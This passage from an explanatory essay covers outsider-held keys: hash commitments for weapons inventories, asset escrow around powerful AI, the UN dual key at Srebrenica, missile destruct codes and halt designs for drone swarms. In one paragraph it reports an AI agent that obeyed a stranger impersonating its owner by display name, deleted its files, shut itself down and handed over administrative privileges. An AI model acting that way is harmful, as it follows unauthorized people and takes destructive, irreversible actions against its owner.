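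Suppose A has meanwhile moved 50 drones off the island and wants to claim that it only ever had 150 there. The altered entry would have a different fingerprint, so B's calculation would not end in 8163. With four-digit fingerprints, A could cheat by trying about 10,000 random numbers until the false entry produced 7745. Philippe and colleagues suggest fingerprints of 256 or 512 bits. Even with 256 bits, finding two texts with the same fingerprint takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a number with 39 digits.

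The random numbers stop B from guessing the entries A hasn't revealed. When A revealed the island, B received 2608, the fingerprint of the tunnel's entry. Without a random number in that entry, B could calculate fingerprints for every likely place and number of drones until one matched. Philippe and colleagues also have the inspectors supply a random number, which shows that the state made its commitment after receiving it.

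For North Korea they would use a much bigger tree. A grid over the country with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart has 151,200 points, and each gets an entry, even if it records only that nothing is there. They expect only 100 to 200 real sites. To reveal one entry, North Korea would supply 18 other fingerprints, where A supplied two. It could also reveal an entry in layers, giving the type of site first and the number of warheads shortly before an inspection.

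### What the fingerprint does not settle

No outsider in this scheme can read the list, so none can leak or sell it, but none can release it either. In an ordinary escrow, the custodian hands over the list when the agreed conditions are met, even if the owner has changed its mind. If A changes its mind under this scheme, B has only the number 8163. The parties could encrypt the list and split the decryption key among several outsiders, as a threshold signature splits a signing key, but enough of those outsiders acting together could then read the list.

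A more serious problem is that A may have left a fifth depot off its list. All of B's calculations would still come out right, and inspectors would find the promised drones at the four listed depots. The fingerprint can show whether A changed the list later, but not whether the list was complete to begin with.

The large grid partly addresses this. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could send North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that point. If the entry listed the site, the two sides could leave the inspection for later. If it was empty, a special inspection would have to show that nothing forbidden was going on there. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives the state a reason to make a complete list from the beginning.

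The argument depends on the rival finding the site by other means, and on the state letting inspectors in at once when it has most to hide. A rival can also use challenges to learn secrets. B might challenge the tunnel only to learn whether the blurred shape in a satellite photograph was a depot, without caring whether it was on the list. The two sides would probably have to limit the number of challenges, which would also give an undeclared site a better chance of going unchallenged.

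The order in which the state reveals its sites also matters. Inspectors would learn more if they could choose at random, but Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea may prefer to begin with places that are already known or less sensitive. The rival would then gain confidence mainly about the sites that matter least. The arrangement does limit the damage if talks fail halfway, since A would have exposed two depots instead of four.

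Even an unopened commitment could be of some use to Iran. Iran could write down now what it believes survived the bombing and where, and publish only the fingerprint of that account. Inspectors who returned years later could then check the evidence against an account that Iran could not have changed since. They would still have to establish whether the account was honest, and Iran itself may not know whether material under collapsed tunnels survived.

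### Keeping the list up to date

Because a fingerprint describes only one moment, Philippe and colleagues would have North Korea freeze production and promise not to move weapons between sites, which satellites could help to monitor. Weapons in a working arsenal keep moving, so *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever somebody moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead. Each commitment builds on the one before, so a state cannot rewrite a warhead's history unnoticed.

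Their main purpose is to cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which the United States believes Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Past treaties counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to see, and left these warheads out. With each update, the state would supply a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. Russia could prove that a warhead had moved from one permitted place to another without telling the United States where either was. Each side could also occasionally challenge the other to reveal selected entries.

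The system has advanced further than most ideas of this kind. The research center that first proposed it showed the State Department a prototype in 2023, and Perry and Zhukov have published working code. Neither government may want to rely on a hash function that the other recommends, so their code combines an American and a Russian function so that the result is secure if either one is.

But a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the records follow the rules, and those records would come from each country's own inventory database. Perry and Zhukov think both governments have strong reasons to keep these databases accurate. A state that kept a second, false set of records might lose track of a warhead, and foreign satellites or intercepted messages might expose the deception.

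This argument works better against false entries than against missing ones. A state could keep one accurate database of all its warheads and enter only nine-tenths of them in the treaty system. Its own staff would not be confused, because the treaty records would be accurate for the warheads they included. To find the missing tenth, the other side would need intelligence or inspections, and the proposal is meant to work without intrusive physical inspections. Philippe and colleagues keep inspections in their design, which makes the design harder for states to accept but gives a rival some chance of catching an omission.

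### Assets as a guarantee

A state can also deposit valuable assets unrelated to the weapons in dispute and agree to lose them if it breaks a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers this for a future in which the United States develops very powerful AI well before its rivals. Those rivals might fear that the United States would use the AI to threaten their survival, and might attack first to prevent that. The United States could try to reassure them by placing money, computer chips or other assets with a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise not to exploit its advantage.

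Patell and Guest see three difficulties. The first is deciding when the owner gets its assets back, because an aggressive government could wait until they are returned and attack the next day. They suggest using assets that can stay in escrow indefinitely while the owner keeps using them. For example, the United States could keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Uranium lacks this advantage, since Iran could not fuel a submarine with uranium that was being stored in Russia.

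The size of the deposit is also hard to settle. A government acting only on self-interest will keep its promise if *p* × *V* is greater than *G*, where *V* is the value of the deposit, *p* is the probability that the custodian would take it, and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. If the gain is 100 and the deposit is 300, the government will keep its promise when the custodian is certain to act, but not when there is only a one-in-four chance that it would dare to, because the expected loss is then 75. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could also make *G* enormous and the owner so rich that today's fortune would seem trivial. They suggest increasing the deposit over time or, more speculatively, using things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

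Finally, a country strong enough to defeat its rivals might also be able to take its deposit back by force. The custodian could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, which would force the aggressor to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time.

The formula leaves out the risk to an owner that keeps its promise. A host able to seize the chips could do so after a mistaken accusation or in an unrelated quarrel. If the owner expects to lose its deposit whatever it does, the deposit gives it no reason to keep its promise. Iran's frozen money may have the same weakness, because a government that doubts it will get the money back has little to gain by making concessions for it.

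Patell and Guest call these ideas exploratory. They think it very unlikely today that the United States would give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way, and far from obvious that it should. They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure of American capabilities and intentions, because a deposit would then only have to make attacking the United States seem less necessary. Even so, the custodian would have to decide, possibly within minutes, that a promise had been broken, and then act against a country that every other government had reason to fear.

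## Has an outsider ever held a key that could stop an attack?

The UN held such a key in Bosnia. From August 1993, NATO aircraft needed the UN's permission to bomb targets there, and NATO respected this requirement. The arrangement became notorious in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica after Dutch peacekeepers had spent days asking for air support.

*The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, reconstructs those days from interviews and classified UN files. Annan had run UN peacekeeping during much of the war, so he was partly judging his own decisions. He criticizes them harshly, but the report also relies on the memories of officers with reputations to protect, and some of the accounts conflict.

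### Who held the two keys

The arrangement came out of a crisis in early August 1993, when Serb forces on Mount Igman were about to cut the last Bosnian government-held road out of Sarajevo. NATO began to prepare air strikes, and some of its members wanted to carry them out "at times and places of NATO's choosing". UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali objected. The UN had lightly armed people all over Bosnia and was responsible for their safety, so he wanted to hear from his special representative in the region before any bombing.

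On August 9 NATO's governing council accepted a "dual key" arrangement for air strikes. The UN force commander, the general in charge of UN troops in the former Yugoslavia, held one key, and the NATO commander for southern Europe held the other. Both had to agree to a strike, and each needed authority from above. The UN Secretary-General had to authorize the first use of air power. After that, his special representative, a civilian official based in Zagreb, usually gave the UN's approval.

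The UN insisted on distinguishing between two uses of the aircraft, "close air support" and "air strikes". Close air support was limited and defensive, and meant attacking forces that were firing on UN troops at that moment. Air strikes were offensive, and could hit targets far from the fighting for a broader military or political purpose. For example, bombing a tank that was shelling a UN post was close air support, while bombing an ammunition bunker in another valley to make the tank's commanders lift a siege was an air strike.

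The UN Secretariat then told its force when it thought the Security Council's resolutions allowed air power: in self-defense, and in response to bombardment of the "safe areas" (Srebrenica and five other places the Council had told the UN to protect from attack), armed incursions into them, or attempts to block UN troops or aid convoys. The force commander drew up more exact criteria but wanted to keep them secret. He argued that if he published the number of casualties that would trigger air strikes, the armies might stay just below it. The proposed treaty breaker for autonomous weapons has the same weakness.

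The key seemed to work well at first. On August 14 the Serbs agreed to pull back from important positions on Mount Igman, and the UN command in Bosnia thought the threat of air strikes was part of the reason.

### The first requests

The UN force first asked for NATO air support on March 12, 1994, when a Serb tank was shelling the safe area of Bihac and some rounds landed near French peacekeepers. No aircraft attacked, because the approval process, which nobody had tried before, took too long.

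In April, Serb forces advanced on Gorazde, another safe area. The UN asked for close air support on April 10, and at 6:26 p.m. American aircraft dropped three bombs on an artillery command post. The shelling stopped but resumed the next day, then stopped again after the UN called the aircraft back in. General Ratko Mladic, the Bosnian Serb commander, threatened to retaliate against UN personnel. On April 14 his forces took about 150 of them hostage, most of them soldiers guarding the collection points for heavy weapons around Sarajevo.

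Two days later, a Serb missile shot down a NATO aircraft as it tried to attack a tank. NATO commanders complained that the UN had made the pilot fly over the target several times to confirm that the tank was attacking. The NATO commander for southern Europe then said he would no longer approve attacks on such small targets, only on strategic ones. NATO, like the UN, could therefore block an attack by refusing. For a time, the UN was willing to request only attacks on small targets, which NATO no longer wanted to make.

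UN officials concluded that the Serbs had advanced on Gorazde in steps, pausing after each to see whether NATO would use force. This suggests that the key's effect depended on what the Serbs expected its holders to do. By the summer of 1995, the Serbs had good reason to think the UN would hesitate.

That May, both sides took heavy weapons out of the collection points around Sarajevo and the fighting grew worse. The UN commander in Bosnia told them to stop firing and return the weapons or face air strikes. When the Serbs did not comply, the special representative authorized strikes at 4:20 p.m. on May 25. At 4:33 a NATO officer told him that six aircraft had hit two ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. The dual key took thirteen minutes once the decision was made and the aircraft were ready.

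The Serbs replied by shelling other safe areas. One shell killed 71 people in Tuzla. NATO bombed six more bunkers the next day, and by that afternoon over 400 UN personnel were hostages or unable to leave their positions. Serb television showed some of them handcuffed to possible targets. The special representative then instructed the force to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of the mandate for the time being.

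The Serbs released the hostages between June 2 and June 18. Meanwhile, the force commander met Mladic, who wanted him to sign a promise that the UN would not use air power again. The commander wrote that he refused. Rumors of a deal worried NATO's secretary general, who asked the UN about them. The UN found no evidence of a deal, though a private understanding might not have left any. The UN had already told its troops to avoid confrontation, so Mladic had little need for a signed promise.

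### Srebrenica, July 6 to 11

Srebrenica lay in a valley in eastern Bosnia, with Serb forces on all the high ground around it. The Dutch battalion had about 150 fighting men against about 2,000 Serbs with tanks and artillery. To get air support, the Dutch commander had to ask his superiors in Tuzla, who passed the request to the UN command for Bosnia in Sarajevo. That command sent it to UN headquarters in Zagreb, where the force commander and the special representative decided. If they approved it, it went to NATO. Officers at any of the lower levels could stop the request.

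| Time | Request or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 6, between 1 and 2 p.m. | The Dutch commander asks for close air support after a tank fires on an observation post | Tuzla agrees, Sarajevo discourages it |
| July 8, early afternoon | He asks again as Serb forces close in on the same post | Sarajevo prefers to withdraw the crew, and Serb soldiers enter at 2:26 p.m. |
| July 9, evening | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a written request with a list of targets | Zagreb keeps it ready in case the Serbs attack a new Dutch position |
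| July 10, about 7 p.m. | The Dutch commander asks as Serb infantry advance on the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo agree, Zagreb waits until morning |
| July 11, about 7:45 a.m. | The Dutch ask after the air strikes they expect fail to arrive | The request reaches Sarajevo at about 10 and Zagreb at about 11 |
| July 11, 12:17 p.m. | The special representative approves close air support | Two aircraft drop two bombs at about 2:40 p.m. |

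On July 6 and 8, the requests never reached the people who held the UN key. The chief of staff in Sarajevo turned them down because he believed they did not meet the force commander's criteria, which he understood to allow air power only as a last resort. Senior staff officers in Zagreb agreed with him. The force commander, the special representative and the Secretary-General were together in Geneva on July 8 for a planned meeting, where nobody mentioned the attack.

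By the evening of July 9, Serb forces were a kilometer from the town and held 30 Dutch soldiers. The UN ordered the rest of the battalion to block the roads from the south, and warned the Serbs in writing that NATO would provide close air support if they attacked this blocking position. The Serbs later tried to go around it. The United Nations suggests they may have read the warning to mean that air power would protect only the peacekeepers. If so, they had learned from the distinction between defensive and offensive bombing where they could attack safely.

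The evening of July 10 was probably the best chance to turn the key. Serb infantry appeared on the heights above the town at about 6:30, and the Dutch fired flares and shot over their heads. At about 7, the force commander heard that NATO aircraft could be ready within an hour and operate at night. He told his staff there were no targets to hit, but one of them replied that they had identified two tanks and some artillery. Later, with the fighting reportedly over for the day, the force commander decided to wait because bombing in the dark might hit friendly troops. The Dutch commander reported that close air support would not be useful then and asked for it to be ready at 6 a.m.

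Around midnight, the Dutch commander told the town's leaders that NATO would launch a massive air strike at 6 a.m. if the Serbs had not withdrawn. He advised the Bosnian government's troops to stay as far as possible from the front line. UN headquarters in Zagreb had planned only to have aircraft in the air, ready to respond if the Serbs attacked again. Officers had passed on the instructions by telephone, so nobody has established where between Sarajevo, Tuzla and Srebrenica the misunderstanding arose.

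The peacekeepers therefore spent the early morning in bunkers expecting air strikes, while headquarters waited for them to report an attack. When they learned that no strikes were coming, they sent a new request. Accounts differ on whether it was incomplete, on the wrong form, or held up by a broken fax line. The aircraft had been flying since 6 a.m. and had to return to Italy to refuel.

The Serbs attacked again at about 11 a.m. They had raised a flag over a bakery in the town by 2:07 p.m., half an hour before NATO's bombs fell. They then threatened to kill their Dutch captives and shell the crowds of refugees. The Dutch defense minister telephoned the special representative and asked him to end the air attack, and NATO stopped at the UN's request. In the following days, Serb forces murdered thousands of the town's men and boys.

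### How much was the key to blame?

The dual key, which let the UN veto the use of NATO's aircraft, was only one of four factors that contributed to what happened during those five days.

Poor communication and confusion over forms wasted most of the last morning. The Serbs did not resume their attack until about 11, so the main harm was that the aircraft were short of fuel when they were needed. The bombs fell almost two and a half hours after the special representative approved the request, but a NATO commander acting without the UN would also have had to refuel his aircraft.

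The hostage crisis in May had led the UN to put the safety of its people first, so officers read the criteria for air power more strictly. In July, holding captives gave the Serbs a way to stop the bombing after it had begun. Removing the UN's veto would not have freed those captives. NATO governments had sent many of the soldiers the Serbs could seize, and one of those governments asked for the attack to end.

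Annan admits that he and his colleagues were "deeply reluctant" to use air power, and fear for hostages was only one reason. They also thought bombing would make the UN a party to the war and disrupt the delivery of aid, and they worried that they might be unable to reverse the decision after turning the key.

The key allowed this caution to prevent an attack. When an attack requires the keyholder's permission, any doubt that no one overcomes has the effect of a refusal. A staff officer in Sarajevo could keep NATO's aircraft away by discouraging the request, without consulting the official keyholder. If NATO had been free to act unless the UN objected, the same officer would have had to persuade his superiors to object to the bombing of tanks that were firing at UN soldiers.

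The refusals on July 6 and 8 may have mattered more than the delay on the last morning. Documents from Serb sources suggest that the attack began with limited aims, and Serb officials from the area have said they decided to take the whole town only when they saw that the UN would not or could not stop them. Bombing the first tank might have changed their minds, as bombing briefly did at Gorazde. It might also have led them to threaten the hostages sooner, so nobody can be sure it would have saved the town.

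The UN also held weapons that the defenders had given up under 1993 agreements. On July 6 their acting commander asked for the weapons back, and the Dutch commander refused. One of the Dutch commander's superiors explained that defending the enclave was the UN's responsibility. The weapons were few and poor, and the UN doubts that they would have changed the outcome. But by accepting UN custody, the defenders had become more dependent on the UN's other key, the one over the aircraft. In the first days of the attack, the UN neither returned the weapons nor approved the use of aircraft to help the defenders. The promise of a dawn air strike made this worse by drawing some of their fighters away from the front line.

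### A general gets the key

On July 21, ministers from 15 countries met in London and warned that any attack on Gorazde would bring a decisive response, including air power. NATO's council then approved air strikes on a wider area if the NATO and UN military commanders agreed they were needed. The special representative worried that this made bombing almost automatic. The Secretary-General supported NATO's plan anyway and transferred the UN's power of approval to the force commander, so a request for air strikes no longer needed a civilian's consent.

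Just after 11 a.m. on August 28, a mortar round killed 37 people in and around Sarajevo's main marketplace. The force commander was away on personal business, so the UN key had passed to the UN commander in Sarajevo. He wanted to use it, but some of his troops were still traveling through Serb-held territory on their way out of Gorazde. He telephoned Mladic to make sure they could pass, without mentioning that his experts had traced the shell to the Serbs, and he was deliberately vague with the press. At about 8 p.m. he turned the key without consulting his UN superiors or the governments that had sent the troops. The Secretariat in New York learned of it six hours later.

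NATO began bombing at 3 a.m. on August 30, and UN artillery fired 600 rounds in support. Three things had changed since Srebrenica, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The UN had a shorter chain of approval, governments had become more willing to use force, and the commander had first moved his exposed soldiers out of reach. But the UN still had to consent, so the dual key itself had not made a strong response impossible.

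The bombing also confirmed Annan's fear about turning the key back. Either commander could have blocked the air strikes at the start, but the two had agreed that the strikes would continue until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so either could now prevent a halt. On August 30 the special representative wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". The force commander offered only to recommend a halt if the Serbs met three conditions, including a complete withdrawal of heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

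The bombing paused on September 1 so that General Janvier, the UN commander, could meet Mladic. They talked for 13 hours without a satisfactory result, and on September 5 the UN and NATO commanders resumed the bombing. The next day, the UN Secretariat worried that aircraft were hitting targets so far from Sarajevo that the operation had gone beyond what either organization had authorized.

In July, by contrast, NATO had stopped when the special representative asked. That was a small mission to protect peacekeepers, and the UN had asked for it. The September campaign was larger, and some of its aims were NATO's or Washington's. The UN's power to prevent an attack therefore did not reliably allow it to end one. A custodian that needs both powers would have to agree on both in advance.

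### Was the UN neutral between the armies?

The UN tried hard to be impartial. Boutros-Ghali complained in March 1994 that some of its new tasks put its troops in the position of thwarting one party's military aims, and he called impartiality essential to their humanitarian work. Some UN officers were reluctant to bomb for the same reason. But NATO and the UN had made the dual-key arrangement between themselves, and it did not depend on the Bosnian government and the Serbs agreeing to let the UN hold a key.

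National governments also had influence over officers serving under the UN. During the debate over air strikes in February 1994, the UN commander in Bosnia tried to persuade his own government to oppose them. On the evening of July 10, 1995, the force commander, who held the key, felt the need to have his chief of staff ask the Dutch defense minister which response the Dutch government would support. The minister replied that his government would accept the commander's decision, even if the Serbs retaliated against the hostages.

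The key could restrain only NATO. Serb gunners did not need anyone's permission to shell Srebrenica, so when the UN withheld its consent, it blocked the response to the attack but not the attack itself. If the two states in the strait had a permission key, it would hold back the drones of both, whereas in Bosnia the UN's caution harmed only the side that could expect help from the air.

By September the UN force no longer even appeared neutral. Its commander in Sarajevo wrote that it was for the time being "in the position of combatants". He had just used the key to help coerce one of the armies, so that army had little reason to trust him with a key to its own weapons.

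### Codes to destroy a missile in flight

Another kind of permission key protects some nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons overseas with "permissive action links", electronic locks that open only with a closely held code, so the soldiers who have the weapon cannot use it without permission. The lock cannot stop a missile after launch.

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to add a key that could halt a missile after launch. He published a short article in 1988, *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War*, and a detailed design in 1990, *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. In the 1990 paper, he pointed out that safety officers could already blow up a test missile that went off course. No American missile with a nuclear warhead had a device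 for this.

In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its nuclear weapons launched by accident or without authorization. Frankel searched archives and questioned officials but found no official American study of how to do this by remote control.

The armed forces left the device out because they feared a false halt more than a failed one. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company's website, quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says that Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range missiles, feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight. The article also quotes an objection by someone named Power, presumably General Thomas Power, who led the command. He thought the mere existence of a recall or self-destruct mechanism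 would let knowledgeable agents turn the weapon into a dud.

In Frankel's system, satellites and sensors at the silos would detect a launch and report it to a control center, where someone would decide whether it was authorized. If it was not, the center would send a coded signal through satellites to the missile, which would destroy itself, and the country would immediately inform the others concerned. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough, assuming that the missile had ten minutes in flight to receive the code and that the transmitter repeated each code six times.

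The destruct code would be a random number matching one stored in the missile. Frankel considered three ways an enemy could get the code and tried to prevent each.

The enemy might try to guess the number. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a fast transmitter could try them all, so the missile would accept only a few attempts. If it allowed 100, the enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 43 million.

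The missile and the control center would change the code regularly, and the enemy might listen in when they did. Frankel proposed that the missile site choose a new random number and encrypt it with another random number that only the site and the center had. An eavesdropper would hear a third random number, which would reveal nothing about the code. The times and frequencies at which the missile listened could also change.

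Theft of the codes was the hardest to prevent. Frankel proposed storing them in separate places, so that a spy at one missile field could endanger only a small part of the arsenal. He also suggested splitting a code among several centers so that any *n* of *m* parts would be enough to rebuild it, much as with a threshold signature. But he conceded that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, who said a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

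Frankel avoided this problem by giving the system a different role in war than in peace. In peacetime, when an accident is the main worry, the missiles would be ready to receive the code. If the owner disconnected the receivers before a deliberate launch, the code would be useless both to an enemy who had stolen it and to anyone who wanted to stop the war.

Digital signatures would solve part of the problem today. Frankel's missile had to contain the same secret number as the control center, so a technician who extracted it could destroy that missile, and any others that used the same code, in flight. A missile that carried only a public key, like the drones in the strait, would contain no secret to steal, though the private key at the control center would remain a target.

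Frankel also saw that the other country would have to believe the missile was gone, or it would have no reason to hold its own fire. Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but people watching the missile approach on radar would not know it was harmless and might retaliate. The missile's owner could also fake its destruction with a conventional explosion that left the warhead intact. He therefore considered setting off a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, where X-ray detectors in space could confirm it. A cruise missile could turn toward an ocean and climb to where radar could see it.

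In this design, the authorities who could order a launch would hold the code themselves, with no neutral custodian, and it would stop only their own side's missiles. Unlike the UN in Bosnia, they would have to act to stop an attack, because a missile that received no signal would fly on to its target. Washington and Moscow had each promised the other to stop a stray missile, but much of Frankel's design went into making sure that neither would hold anything that could stop the other's missiles.

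## How would a halt key for autonomous weapons work?

Frankel's destruct code would have stayed with the country that owned the missile. In the strait, an outsider would hold the code, and it would have to stop both A's and B's drones at almost the same moment. Nobody seems to have built such a system, but engineers have designed off-switches for AI chips, and regulators have long experience of stopping trains, chemical plants and aircraft.

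A and B would need rules as well as a switch. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) argues that these rules must settle who may use the switch, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez examined forty instruments on AI governance and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume, so A and B would have to write most of the rules themselves.

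### One order from start to finish

If one of A's drones hits B's patrol boat and B's swarm opens fire, the custodian first has to find out. It could use its own radar or rely on reports from the two swarms, though their owners might falsify these. A and B would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a clash, for example ten shots within five seconds. Even then, someone may misread the signs. In 2014, staff at a DuPont plant in Texas thought high-pressure alarms came from a familiar fault, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

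Next, the custodian has to decide whether to use the key. People often fail to stop something even when they can. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. A duty officer in the strait would have another reason to hesitate, because whichever side was winning would probably accuse him of helping the other.

If he decides to act, he signs an order such as "Order 58: all drones in the strait hold fire at 14:03:20. Ignore this order if it arrives after 14:04." Setting the stop time slightly in the future lets both swarms stop together, even if one receives the order a few seconds late.

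The drones need both the number and the deadline to reject old orders. Each drone ignores any order numbered no higher than the last one it accepted. But an enemy might jam order 58, record it, and transmit it a week later to drones that had never received it. A drone with a reliable clock would reject the replayed order because the deadline had passed.

The order then has to reach the drones. A geostationary satellite stays about 35,800 kilometers above the equator, so a signal relayed through it travels at least 71,600 kilometers. At the speed of light, this takes about a quarter of a second.

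Each drone checks the signature, the number and the deadline. Some AI systems lack a basic check on who is giving the order. Perez describes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, that took instructions from a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

A drone that switched itself off as soon as it accepted the order would fall into the sea. Chemical plant operators face a similar problem, since an abrupt halt can cause the leak they want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. The drones might first hold fire and keep circling, then withdraw to their own side of the strait before they run out of fuel. Missiles already in the air would still land after 14:03:20, so A and B would need to agree on a short grace period during which an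 explosion wouldn't count as a violation.

A stop can also fail later. In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut it down as railway instructions directed, which left nothing to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Drones would likewise need instructions for the hour after a halt, as well as for the halt itself.

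After stopping, each drone sends back a signed confirmation, and the custodian tells both governments how many have replied. The count matters because people who get no response may act on their own. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no reaction, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a government that had stopped its drones and heard nothing about the other side's might order its own to start firing again. But a missing confirmation could mean that a drone is jammed, destroyed or still fighting. Even a genuine confirmation shows only that the receiver processed the order, so the custodian would still need radar to check whether the shooting had stopped.

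Finally, someone has to decide when the halt ends. It could be open-ended, like the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes, the American aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. A and B may not accept an open-ended halt, since either might be attacked with other weapons while its drones were idle. The halt could instead lapse after six hours unless the custodian renewed it. That would limit the damage from a false halt, but both sides would know when the fighting might restart.

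The times in this table are invented, except for the satellite relay.

| Step | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Sensors detect the clash and report it | 5 |
| The duty officer decides that it warrants a stop | 120 |
| Other officials confirm and sign | 20 |
| The satellite relays the order | 0.25 |
| The drones check the order and hold fire | 1 |
| The satellite relays the confirmation | 0.25 |
| Total | 146.5 |

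People account for 140 of these seconds and the satellite for half a second, so a faster radio link would save almost nothing. Most of the delay in Bosnia was also on the ground. If the swarms can destroy each other in ninety seconds, the order arrives almost a minute too late.

A computer could save those 140 seconds by signing a five-minute halt as soon as the agreed trigger occurred. The drones would hold fire about six seconds after the clash began, and officials would use the five minutes to decide whether to extend the halt. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that human oversight may only delay escalation unless a mechanism can halt all sides, which is an argument for something like this automatic halt. But an aggressor could deliberately set off the trigger right after its own first strike.

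### A stop command or a license that runs out

Order 58 is a stop command, and it fails if an enemy jams it. A drone that receives nothing goes on fighting.

The custodian could instead issue licenses to fire that expire after *T* seconds, and stop both swarms by not renewing them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses the same principle for AI chips, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places.

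Railways have treated silence as a reason to stop since the nineteenth century. Their crews warned approaching trains by placing small explosive charges on the rail. Under the London Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. This rule suits trains, which are usually safer standing still when something is wrong ahead, but a drone that stops fighting may leave the ship it was protecting open to attack. An enemy can cause this by jamming the licenses for longer than *T*.

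| | Stop command | License, *T* = 10 seconds | License, *T* = 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop after the decision, with a clear link | About a second | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 10 minutes |
| Time to stop if an enemy jams the link | No stop | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 10 minutes |
| Jamming that disarms a defender | None | More than 10 seconds | More than 10 minutes |
| Fewest licenses per drone per day | None | 8,640 | 144 |

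With a ten-second license, the custodian could cut short a ninety-second battle if it decided quickly, whereas a ten-minute license would let the swarms fight six such battles before they had to stop. But the shorter license would also make it easy for an enemy to disarm the other side, since it would have to jam for only ten seconds.

*T* must be longer than the longest jamming the enemy can keep up, and shorter than the length of the battle minus the time needed for a decision. In a 90-second battle with an automatic decision after five seconds, *T* must be under 85 seconds. If the enemy can jam for 90 seconds, no value of *T* works. If people take 140 seconds to decide, no value works even without jamming, because the battle ends before they decide.

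The short license also changes the custodian's role, because no official can approve 8,640 licenses a day. A computer would send them until someone told it to stop. If the duty officer fell asleep, the drones would keep fighting, just as they would with a stop command. The only remaining advantage over a stop command would be that jamming could not block the stop. An official could approve a license every ten minutes, but after a few quiet weeks he would probably do it without much thought.

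A and B could combine the two designs. A stop command would halt most drones within seconds, and any that had not received it would stop when their ten-minute licenses expired. Jamming could still prevent a stop during the first ninety seconds, but it could not keep the swarms fighting for hours.

The custodian could also link the licenses, renewing A's only while B's drones confirmed that they were receiving theirs. If A jammed B, the custodian would notice within a second or two and stop renewing A's licenses, so A would be disarmed almost as soon as B. However, B could then disarm both sides by going silent, and a third country could do the same by jamming either of them.

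Armed forces may dislike any of these links. Sauer's *Stopping Killer Robots* explains that weapons autonomy appeals to them partly because it removes a communication link that an enemy can disrupt and that may reveal the weapon's location. A license would restore the link, and regular confirmations would make the drones easier to find.

The designs also differ in what happens if someone destroys the custodian's private key. In a design that uses a stop command, nobody could send the command, and the swarms would keep fighting. In one that uses licenses, neither side could use its drones again until technicians had installed a new public key in each one. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though this also gives a thief more chances to steal the key.

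### Three custodians out of five

A single custodian can lose its connection, and an enemy can bribe or threaten it. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when A and B need it and a 5 percent chance of being under an enemy's control. The risk of a failed halt is then 10 percent, and the risk of a false halt is 5 percent.

Now suppose A and B appoint five custodians with the same risks and require any three signatures. A halt fails if at least three custodians are unreachable. There are ten ways to choose three custodians out of five, so the chance that exactly three are unreachable is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. Adding the much smaller chances for four and five gives about 0.9 percent. The same calculation with 5 percent instead of 10 gives a false-halt risk of about 0.1 percent.

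The first figure is a little optimistic, because a custodian controlled by an enemy can also refuse to sign a needed halt. If each custodian has a 15 percent chance of being either unreachable or controlled, the risk of a failed halt is about 2.7 percent, still far below the 15 percent risk with one custodian.

This all assumes that the five fail independently. They might all rely on the same powerful country for trade or protection, and that country could tell them not to sign. They might also have bought their signing equipment from the same supplier, so that one flaw could let an attacker into all five. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a single cause stops all five from signing, and a 2 percent chance that a single cause puts all five under an enemy's control.

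| Illustrative case | Failed halt | False halt |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 5% |
| Any three of five, independent | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five, with the shared causes added | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Five that always fail together | 10% | 5% |

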